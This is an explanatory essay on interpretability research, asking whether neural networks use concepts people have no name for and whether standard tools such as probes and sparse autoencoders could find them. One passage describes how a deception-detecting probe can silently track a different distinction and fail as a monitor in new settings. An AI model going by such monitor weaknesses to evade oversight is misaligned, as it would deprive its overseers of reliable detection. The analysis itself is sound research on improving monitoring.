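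To test whether the agent followed these routes, the team built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a longer one. They added the "never" direction along the short route and a movement direction at the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. With random directions of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The box intervention succeeded less often in the first layer, in 56.2% of attempts.

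In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that they could read another DRC's plans without probes. The network has 96 channels, each with one number per square. In one channel, a high number on a square might mean that the agent will push a box right from there. Other channels do the same for other directions and for the agent's own steps, and the team counted 59 of these "path channels" in total. Erasing what the path channels had stored from the previous step caused a 57.6% drop in the share of levels solved, while erasing the other 37 channels caused a 10.5% drop. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a 41.3% drop, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

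Editing the channels for box movements redirected the agent 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes did worse because they give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

They also found that the agent prefers shorter routes even though the path channels don't represent a route's length. The network extends routes a few squares at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet first. The team used this mechanism to make the agent take the longer of two routes. Someone could have spent a long time looking for a "route length" feature, because the agent's behaviour suggests that there should be one.

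The Sokoban agents are probably the best match for Sutton's proposal, because they represent a square partly in terms of what they will do there. But Taufeeque and colleagues also found eight channels that mostly record where the targets, boxes and agent are, and the path channels are easy to understand once explained. The team could not label 21 channels, and some of these could contain something stranger. However, all 21 were among the 37 channels whose erasure had a fairly small effect, so they are unlikely to be central to the agent's long-term planning.

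### An ideal observer's probabilities

Sequence predictors often have to infer something their input doesn't show directly. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) compared transformers with an ideal observer like the one in the lamp example. They call the observer's list of probabilities for the hidden states a belief state.

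One of their examples is a process that prints 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and then starts again. An observer who doesn't know the process's position in this cycle starts by giving each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first digit the observer sees is a 1, it could be the fixed 1 or a random 1, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. So there is a 2/3 chance that the random digit comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does.

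| Seen so far | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random digit next | Chance of 1 next | Chance of 1, 1 next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The next digit is as likely to be a 1 after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", but the belief states are different. A model that treated the two histories alike would predict the next digit just as well, but it would predict later digits less accurately.

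Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on two harder processes. One has three hidden states, and its belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The team fitted a linear map from the transformer's activations to the ideal observer's probabilities, and the same fractal appeared. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input, so the fitting method had not created it. The other process generates two random digits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. For this process, distances between activations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The activations therefore preserved distinctions that were not needed to predict the next digit.

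The transformer's activations may represent the hidden states, but they could equally be a predictive state representation, which consists of predictions about future digits and has no hidden states. Any such prediction is a weighted sum of the hidden-state probabilities, so if a linear map can recover the probabilities from the activations, a linear map can also recover the predictions. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden-state models can generate the same process. They did not test how the network updates the probabilities, and their processes had at most five hidden states.

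Researchers have since studied how the networks build and organise these beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that the fractal partway through the network differs from the ideal observer's, because attention can only add contributions from earlier tokens. Someone who examined only that stage would find an intricate, unfamiliar pattern and could miss that it is an intermediate step in a familiar calculation.

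Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of the processes' hidden states would take 242 dimensions, but tracking each process separately takes 10. The transformers used about 10. Early in training, they tended to represent the processes separately even when the processes were not fully independent and separating them made predictions worse. Separate representations should make models easier to study, although people may not have names for the parts.

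*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The directions were ordered in a ring, with a 5% chance at each token of switching to a neighbouring one. A smaller transformer, trained only on the resulting text, learned to track which direction was active. A probe on its activations identified the direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing.

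No reader of these documents would have a word for this eight-way distinction, and Jerpelea deliberately chose directions that were hard to recognise, so the experiment comes fairly close to showing that a model can learn an unnamed concept from text. However, the match with the ideal observer's probabilities was moderate, with an R² of 0.49. A control model trained on text in which the direction jumped at random reached 0.41 on the same documents, so most of the score did not depend on having learned the ring. The stronger evidence for the ring is that, of 2,520 possible circular orders of the eight directions, the true one fitted the model's activations best, which was not the case for the control models. Jerpelea also knew exactly what to look for, which would not be true of a concept that a model had learned by itself.

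### Do human chess concepts disappear in deeper layers?

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reported that a chess model's internal representations become less human-like in layers closer to its output. The model, an 18-layer transformer, plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. The team trained probes to detect six human concepts at four depths in the model, using positions that experts had labelled with those concepts. They included control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is well supported deep in enemy territory).

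| Layer | Typical accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | About 80–85% with the best method |
| 15 | About 50–65% |

Accuracy also fell when Lomasov and colleagues trained probes on ordinary chess and tested them on Chess960, a variant with shuffled starting positions. For knight outposts, it fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. They conclude that the deeper layers "drift toward alien representations".

This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The black/white probes on Othello-GPT also did badly, but the model turned out to represent the same board in other terms. A chess concept could still be present at layer 15 in a form that these probes cannot detect. It could also be gone because earlier layers had already used it and the last layers may not need it to produce a move.

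The results themselves suggest that the probes were weak. The most flexible of the three methods reads the activations for every token in a layer, whereas the others read only one token. With the right weights, it could ignore the extra tokens and do exactly what the simpler logistic regression does. But it scored lowest, for example 62.3% on knight outposts compared with 79.6% for logistic regression. The information was clearly in the activations, so the flexible probe must have failed to learn how to use it, perhaps because there were only about 1,500 labelled positions of ordinary chess. The other probes might have failed at layer 15 for similar reasons.

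Lomasov and colleagues report no interventions and no comparison with an untrained network. To show that the model has a non-human concept, they would have to find what layer 15 represents instead and show that changing it changes the move. Schut's team had looked for new concepts directly in AlphaZero.

### A different ontology or a collection of shortcuts?

A model might also match no human concept because it has no consistent concept. It could rely on many narrow rules, each of which works in some situations. This differs from having an unfamiliar ontology, a set of distinctions that the model applies consistently. We can test for consistency without knowing how the model encodes anything. If two histories lead to the same situation, a model that tracks the situation should make the same predictions after both.

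Some versions of Othello-GPT fail this test. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Vafa and colleagues tested a version trained on real championship games. The model would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, it mostly went on to produce invalid games. The version trained on random games did not have this problem. Yet Li and colleagues' original study had used nonlinear probes to recover the board from the championship model with about 90% accuracy. Researchers may therefore be able to read the board from a model that does not treat the same position consistently.

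Even the better model may combine a representation of the board with simpler rules. Nanda and colleagues found that from about halfway through a game, it often settled on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Late in the game most squares are full and most empty ones are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. But editing the model's internal board still changed its late-game predictions as expected. Other studies, including "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", have traced individual neurons that apply particular cases of the trapping rule. I would not call this a different ontology, since these narrow rules seem to work largely from a shared representation of the board.

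In 2025, Vafa and colleagues reported a related result for orbits. They trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets, which it did accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the law that best fitted them changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The departure from Newton alone could mean that the model had a coherent physics of its own rather than shortcuts, because orbits can be predicted without forces. Kepler described the planets' paths decades before Newton explained them. But a single alternative physics should have given the same law for every sample, so the model probably had no one concept of gravity, human or otherwise, for an interpreter to find.

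## Do capable models converge on human concepts?

Othello-GPT and the Sokoban agents use concepts that people can recognise, though researchers had to look in the right way to find them. That could be because people designed the games. But some researchers think the reason is more general, and that certain concepts are so useful for dealing with the world that almost any capable learner will arrive at them.

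### Natural abstractions

In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) suggests that, in much of the world, only a little information about a system matters elsewhere or later. For example, a gear contains many atoms, but you can predict its effect on the rest of the gearbox from its angle of rotation alone. When balls bounce around in a sealed box, all information about their starting state is soon lost except for quantities that never change, such as their number and total energy.

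Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that most physical systems affect distant things only through a summary much smaller than the system itself. The second, human-compatibility, is that the concepts people use every day are these summaries. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of minds learn roughly the same summaries.

Abstractability and convergence could be true even if human-compatibility is false, in which case AI systems would agree with one another on concepts that people lack. Human-compatibility seems more plausible for the concept of a tree than for the concept of justice, which may depend heavily on human instincts and history. Even minds that share a world may not need all the same concepts. For example, people who have always lived on a tropical island have little use for the concept of snow.

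### When translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a more precise result. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a model of two observations, X₁ and X₂, and their models give the same probabilities for them. Each model explains the observations with a latent, which is a quantity that nobody observes directly. Alice's is Λ_A and Bob's is Λ_B. Both latents must satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that once you know the latent, neither observation tells you anything more about the other:

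P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A latent is redundant if either observation is enough to determine it:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent satisfies both conditions. An example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. You could measure it from either of two well-separated portions of the gas, and once you know it, knowing the positions of the molecules in one portion doesn't help you predict those in the other.

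The theorem is that Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. A natural latent is enough because X₁ and X₂ each determine it, and any information they share must be in Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines it too. Hers has to be natural because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. Her latent is a function of his in both cases only if each observation determines it, which is the redundancy condition.

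The conditions only need to hold approximately. If ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that either observation leaves, then Bob's latent determines Alice's to within

ε_med + 2ε_red bits

In the lamp example, let X₁ be the agent's first 20 looks and X₂ the next 20. The room explains why the two batches are alike, and either batch alone leaves less than 0.001 bits of uncertainty about which room it is. So any latent that accounts for the link between the batches must leave at most 0.002 bits of uncertainty about the room. The agent's p meets this bound because after 20 looks it is almost always close to 0.9 or 0.2. The guarantee doesn't extend to a pair of single looks, because one look leaves about 0.6 bits of uncertainty.

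If a human concept is a natural latent, then the AI's latent contains it, which is a reason to expect that we can find some human concepts inside AI models. But the AI's latent may also contain a great deal that people have no concept for. The guarantee that people can express the AI's latent in terms of their own holds only if the AI's latent is itself a natural latent.

The theorem also assumes that both sides make the same predictions, which an agent like MuZero doesn't need to do if it only has to predict values correctly. Some pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observations are independent given something that each of them determines. Wentworth and Lorell expect systems with limited capacity to favour natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest latent that mediates between the observations, but they don't prove that training finds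 them.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Experiments also suggest that separately trained networks become alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, pictures and text are different shadows of the same reality.

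To compare a vision model with a language model, they took 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each with its caption. They gave the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model. For each item i, they then found the k = 10 items with the most similar activations in each model, and measured how much the two lists overlapped:

score = average of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Here N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists of neighbours. Identical lists give a score of 1, and unrelated models would get about 0.01. More capable language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, so the models shared fewer than two in ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

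They argue that convergence should increase with scale because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and because larger networks are more likely to find the best of them. They also prove that it happens in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs chosen at random. Under mild conditions, its best solution f satisfies

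f(a) · f(b) = log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of a and b occurring close together. The right-hand side depends only on the events, so a network that sees pictures and one that reads descriptions will learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and text don't carry exactly the same information. As Huh and colleagues say, a description can't convey everything about watching a total eclipse, and it is hard to draw "I believe in the freedom of speech". *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) later gave a theorem with other conditions under which models trained on different kinds of data learn the same representation up to a rotation. A rotation keeps every distinction, so the models would differ only in how they encode what they know. The paper also suggests that predicting the next token is an inefficient way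 to reach a shared representation, which would explain why language models only partly match vision models.

### How much of the convergence is real?

Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that widely used similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common.

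One cause is width, which is how many numbers there are in each activation. Suppose two models produce independent random activations with d₁ and d₂ numbers, each with a variance of 1. If researchers compare them on n items, the squared covariances between the two sets of numbers should add up to

d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

on average, rather than to zero. This inflates global scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of items at once. It doesn't affect the nearest-neighbour score in the same way, because the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1) however wide the models are.

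The other cause is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 40-layer models provide 1,600 chances of a lucky match, compared with 100 for two 10-layer models.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and then repeating the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They set a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

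calibrated score = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For example, if shuffled captions can reach 0.25, a real score of 0.30 becomes 0.07. The next table shows how each score correlates with the language model's ability across 204 pairs of models.

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another global measure | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

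These figures measure how closely agreement tracks ability, not how much agreement there is. Gröger and colleagues found little evidence of global convergence, but concluded that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbours, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The models don't agree on the distances between neighbours, just as two maps could show the same towns as nearest to London but show different distances to them.

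Even the agreement on neighbours may be fairly coarse. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that the ten nearest items out of 1,024 are the nearest 1%, so models can score decently by agreeing on broad categories. When the team searched 15 million items instead, the score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. The agreement between vision and language models returned when the team again counted the nearest 1% as neighbours.

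Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, likewise argue that the Platonic hypothesis is about a very strong kind of agreement, while the evidence for it concerns a weak kind. It is less clear whether agreement is still increasing. Koepke and colleagues measured language models' ability with reasoning tests and found that agreement levelled off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that agreement keeps increasing as long as the captions are clean and informative, though vision and language models still agree much less than models of the same kind.

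### Two models can agree without agreeing with people

None of these scores involves human judgement, so a high score would not show that the models' shared concepts are human ones. Two networks trained on retinal photographs might well use the same pattern to predict a patient's sex, even if eye doctors cannot see that pattern. More generally, Pierucci and colleagues point out that two systems could converge on a distinction that has no adequate human description.

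Disagreement between models doesn't show that their concepts are alien, because the models may be picking up on different similarities that people also understand. In an example from Koepke and colleagues, a vision model might match a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model might match the photograph's caption with one about the same make of car.

Some evidence of agreement with people is more direct. Huh and colleagues found that models trained on text arrange colours roughly as people perceive them, and that the same arrangement can be recovered from which colours appear together in images. But they also suggest that AI researchers tend to build systems that think like people, which could make models converge on human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. Today's models also learn from photographs people chose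 to take and text people chose to write. We would need to study capable models trained on data that people didn't select in this way to find out how much of the convergence comes from the world itself.

### Are most neurons readable?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had badly underestimated how readable neural networks are. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped develop the view that the essay rejects, which is that networks run out of neurons and store unrelated concepts in the same ones. This is called superposition. For example, a famous neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If networks do mix concepts this way, researchers may have to train a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate them.

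Cammarata now thinks InceptionV1 was hard to interpret because of its architecture and the weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. Smaller versions had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, but didn't mix unrelated things together.

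The essay also reports preliminary audits of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model. Presumably, a neuron's positive and negative activity count as separate poles.

| Estimated share of neuron poles | Result |
|---|---|
| Roughly 90% | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| About 7% | Two related jobs |
| About 2–4% | Not yet understood |

In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure. The essay attributes much of the apparent mixing of meanings to neurons that start with one meaning and add related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

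Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether you include weak activity. But if they are even roughly right, they are good evidence against the idea that language models consist mostly of concepts we can't recognise, though weaker evidence that there are no such concepts. A model of this size has over a million neurons, so 2–4% could still be tens of thousands of neurons. A neuron's label might also be only approximately right, as Hewitt and colleagues suspect of the "sentiment neuron". And a model can spread a concept over many neurons, so each neuron could have a sensible label even if the combination had none.

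A more basic objection is that readable neurons don't yet explain complex behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that we already know exactly what every part of a network does in mathematical terms, and still don't understand the whole. They warn that low-level explanations may be hard or even impossible to turn into higher-level ones. Labels for neurons are a big improvement on raw numbers, but someone could understand every label and still miss what the neurons do together. Cammarata also studies circuits, which are groups of connected neurons. This work should be judged by whether it can explain why a model chose a plan or told a lie.

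### What happens beyond human ability?

Even if today's models are readable, more capable ones might not be. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described how Olah, a pioneer of neural network interpretability, expected readability to change with capability. Olah conjectured that very simple models are easy to understand, while somewhat better ones are confusing because they can't yet represent the right concepts and rely on muddled substitutes. Concepts would then become clearer as models approach human ability, and increasingly alien as models surpass it.

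In Cammarata's results, retrained InceptionV1 models were broadly readable at every size across a 300-fold range, so a lack of capacity doesn't seem to explain the confusing stage. But we can learn little from those results about models far beyond human ability. AlphaZero is a better test because it plays chess much better than any person. Grandmasters could still learn some of its ideas, but Schut's team had deliberately selected teachable ones, so we don't know how many of its other ideas could not be taught.

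The natural abstraction hypothesis is also compatible with Olah's conjecture. A more capable system could notice summaries of the world that are as natural as temperature but that nobody has discovered. People had no concept of temperature for most of history. If the alien concepts arise this way, people might be able to learn them, as they learned about temperature.

### Patterns that people don't see

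There is good evidence that networks use some real patterns that people overlook. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues demonstrated this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered each image in a collection very slightly until a trained classifier gave it a randomly chosen label, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They then made a new training set from the altered images and their new labels, almost all of which looked wrong to a person.

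A new network trained only on these images could still recognise unaltered photographs. On a set with ten categories, it got about 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing. It could not have learned this from the visible animals, because the labels had nothing to do with them. So the tiny alterations must have contained patterns that help to tell cats from dogs.

Later work suggests that these patterns are less universal, and less foreign to human vision, than they first seemed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Ang Li and colleagues found that the patterns were of little use to networks trained in other ways, such as by filling in missing parts of images, whereas the patterns people rely on transferred well. Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) showed people pairs of subtly altered images and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the image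 altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance. Human vision may therefore pick up some of the same information, though too weakly for anyone to notice.

Language models also seem to organise familiar categories differently from people. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Chen Shani and colleagues compared models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as birds and furniture. The models grouped the items into broadly human categories but were poor at capturing how typical people consider each item. For example, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin.

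Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories by

complexity + β × distortion

where complexity is the information needed to specify an item's category, distortion is how much the items within a category differ, and β sets the balance between them. By this measure the models' categories were more efficient than people's. Shani and colleagues suggest that people accept some inefficiency in exchange for richer concepts that they can adapt to different situations. Part of the difference may come from the method, which found the models' categories with an algorithm that minimises distortion. In any case, a model that thinks of penguins as ordinary birds has a slightly different concept of a bird, which is a long way from having a concept that nobody could understand.

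### Possible distinctions and actual ones

Pierucci and colleagues give two more general arguments. One is the cardinality argument, that possible distinctions outnumber finite descriptions. If a network's activations could take infinitely many values, a theorem by Georg Cantor implies that the possible properties (collections of those values) can't all be put in a numbered list. But every finite description can be, whether it is in English, mathematics or code. So some properties have no finite description. In a real network the number of states is finite, but if there are N of them there are

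2ᴺ

possible properties, and most of these would take an impossibly long description.

This is correct, but no trained model can use the indescribable distinctions that Cantor's theorem shows exist. A model is a computer program with a finite list of weights, so we can describe any distinction it computes by giving the program and saying which result to look for.

A serious problem still remains, because billions of weights are a finite description that nobody can understand. The question is then whether a distinction can be described briefly enough in terms people can follow, and counting the possible distinctions doesn't help answer that.

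The other argument is that researchers mostly find human concepts because those are what they look for. Even when a method doesn't start with human labels, researchers usually judge it by whether people can name the results. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Fermi's puzzle about why we see no aliens in such a large universe. They suggest that we may have been looking in the wrong places.

The search-bias argument is a good reason not to treat the concepts found so far as a fair sample, but it is no reason by itself to think that the missing ones are alien. To test whether they are, researchers could sample parts of a model at random, keep those that affect its output, and see how many they can explain well enough to predict what those parts do on new inputs, counting every failure. Cammarata's audits are a step in this direction because they begin with the model's own neurons, and they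 count against a strong version of the argument. Sampling combinations of neurons instead could still change the result.

Researchers could also measure the bias by planting concepts in a model, as Jerpelea did, and checking which ones their tools find. Suppose the tools found 90% of the planted concepts that have names but only 10% of those that don't. If 4% of the concepts they found in an ordinary model had no name, the true share of unnamed concepts in that model would be about 27%.

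### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that interpretability depends on an assumption they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Roughly, if a network has learned to handle new inputs well, people can understand how it does so. The strong form of the principle covers everything important to the network's behaviour, and the weak form covers most of it. People are assumed to have plenty of time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The principle would be false if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts", which matter to the model but which people could never understand.

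Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer this as a conjecture, without arguing that it is true. They hope that some minds are universal explainers, much as any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. But simulating a network isn't enough to understand it. With enough time and paper, a person could do all of a network's arithmetic by hand and learn nothing about why it gave a particular answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They leave it to future work to define which minds the principle applies to, so the strong form isn't yet precise enough to prove or refute.

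The weak form is easier to believe, and Cammarata's audits give it some support. But how reassuring it is depends on how we measure "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest using the share of a network's behaviour that people can explain. By that measure, we could explain 99% of a model's behaviour and still not understand the decision that worried us.

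## What do standard interpretability tools do with a concept that has no name?

If a model's decision depended on a concept that people have no word for, researchers could easily miss it, because all the standard interpretability tools use human concepts at some point. Some tools need a concept before they can start. Others find patterns first, and people or language models name them afterwards.

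### Tools that need a concept at the start

A probe can only detect a property that someone has labelled. Pierucci and colleagues point out that several other common tools also depend on concepts that people supply.

| Tool | What people supply | What they get back |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Inputs labelled with a property | A classifier that predicts the property from activations |
| Concept activation vectors (TCAV) | Examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes | A direction for the concept, and how sensitive an output such as "zebra" is to it |
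| Network Dissection | A fixed list of visual concepts, such as objects, textures and colours | How well each unit matches each concept on the list |
| Contrastive steering vector | Inputs that differ in a chosen property | The difference in activations, which researchers can add to change behaviour |
| Concept bottleneck model | A list of concepts, with labels for each | A model that decides using scores for those concepts |

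None of these tools can return a concept that nobody put in. If a unit in an image model tracks something that isn't on Network Dissection's list, the method can at best return the listed concept that overlaps with it most.

Concept bottleneck models are the strictest of these tools, because they force every decision through named concepts. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, use a version that calculates a score c for each concept and then combines the scores:

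probability = σ(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Here σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Such a model loses accuracy when the task depends on something missing from the list. Engineers can add a side channel that carries other information past the concepts, but then people can't see everything the decision depends on.

Information can also leak through the concept scores. Suppose a model has to tell gulls from terns, its only concept is "white upperparts", and every bird in the data has them, so the concept should be useless. The model could still learn to give gulls a score of 0.99 and terns 0.95, and then calculate σ(100c − 97), where c is the score. This gives an 88% probability of "gull" for the gulls and 12% for the terns. Anyone reading the scores would see only that all the birds have white upperparts. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 before the last step would expose the leak, because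 the model could no longer tell the birds apart. The hidden information in this example is the species, which has a name, but a distinction with no name could leak in the same way.

### When a probe finds the nearest match

Suppose a company wants to detect deceptive replies, but its model uses D, a distinction nobody has named, instead of the concept of deception. D matches the deception label on 950 of the company's 1,000 test cases. A probe trained on deception labels may learn to read D, because D is what the activations contain. The probe then scores 95% and looks like a good deception probe with a little noise.

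If C and D differ in a fraction e of cases, the probe's accuracy is 1 − e. In a new setting where they differ 80% of the time, the monitor is right only 20% of the time, and the company could not have predicted this from the original score.

Intervening on ordinary test cases wouldn't help much, because deleting the probe's direction removes D, and in 95% of cases this looks just like removing C. The 50 errors are more informative. If the probe is just noisy, most of them should disappear when someone rewrites the cases to make the right answer obvious. If they persist, researchers can write many more cases like them, until they have a test set on which the probe and the human labels usually disagree. The negated statements on which the truth probes failed were roughly this kind of test set.

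Researchers can then take two of these inputs with the same label for C but different probe readings, and swap their activations along the probe's direction. If the model's behaviour switches too, it depends on what the probe measures, and C is the wrong name for that. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may still be using C, in a part of its activations that the probe doesn't measure.

Even a clear mismatch doesn't show that D is a foreign concept, because D could be something ordinary, such as whether the reply contradicts what the user said earlier.

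### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a learned direction, and each z is the strength of that feature for the current input. Most of the strengths should be zero. The standard version learns by minimising the average of

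‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used dictionaries of 73,728 features for the language model Gemma-2-2B, whose activations have 2,304 numbers.

This objective doesn't refer to human concepts, so a sparse autoencoder could in principle find a concept that nobody was looking for. *Position* (2025) recommends using the method for this purpose. But the objective assumes that concepts are directions and that only a few are active at a time. A concept with another shape, such as the circle for the days of the week, might be split into several features instead of one.

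### How the features get their names

Researchers use language models to label features because nobody can read tens of thousands of them by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where each feature was active. They then gave another language model 40 short passages per feature, with the active words marked, and asked for a description. One feature was active in phrases such as "forced to retreat" and "quickly circle back", and its label described words for movement or change that often indicate a return. Labelling a million features this way would cost about $200.

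Researchers score a label by testing how well a language model can use it to predict the feature's activity on other passages. In simulation scoring, the language model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. In detection, it picks out the passages in which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones on which the feature is active. Detection and fuzzing are usually scored on a scale where guessing gets about 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

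This procedure normally produces a label whether or not an adequate one exists, and a rough label can score very well. Suppose a feature is active in 0.1% of passages, and its label fits all of those but also 1% of the others. On a test with equal numbers of active and random passages, the label would be right 99.5% of the time. But in ordinary text, only about 9% of the passages that fit the label would activate the feature. To expose this, the test would need to include passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

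A low score is just as hard to interpret. Paulo and colleagues found a feature with a detection score of only 0.6, and the text that activated it had no simple description. But when they activated the feature artificially, the model produced words related to reputation. The feature had an ordinary meaning, which was clearer from the model's output than from the text that activated it. Paulo and colleagues therefore also propose scoring a label by how much the probability a language model assigns to it rises when the model is given text produced with the feature switched on. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) argues that a summary of the text around a feature can't specify what the feature changes in the model's computation.

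Scores also depend heavily on chance. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly using different random samples of passages. They measured reliability by

variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

which is 1 if each feature always gets the same score. For detection, the reliability across samples was 0.18 for one model and 0.07 for another. The ten best-labelled features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as chance would predict. A list of the worst-labelled features, where someone might look for nameless concepts, could easily be just as unstable.

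### What the autoencoder leaves out

A sparse autoencoder never reconstructs the activations perfectly. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B, fully trained autoencoders explained about 85% of the variance. That figure alone doesn't show whether the other 15% contains the concepts that people lack.

However, the same team built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, combining about 20 at a time and using some much more often than others. All four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The directions they recovered were almost all among the most common. The missing directions were no stranger than the rest, so this was a weakness of the tool. An autoencoder would probably miss a rare concept whether it was model-native or human.

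Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real activations with some parts fixed at random values, or kept close to them. These did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading known concepts from individual features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing specific facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

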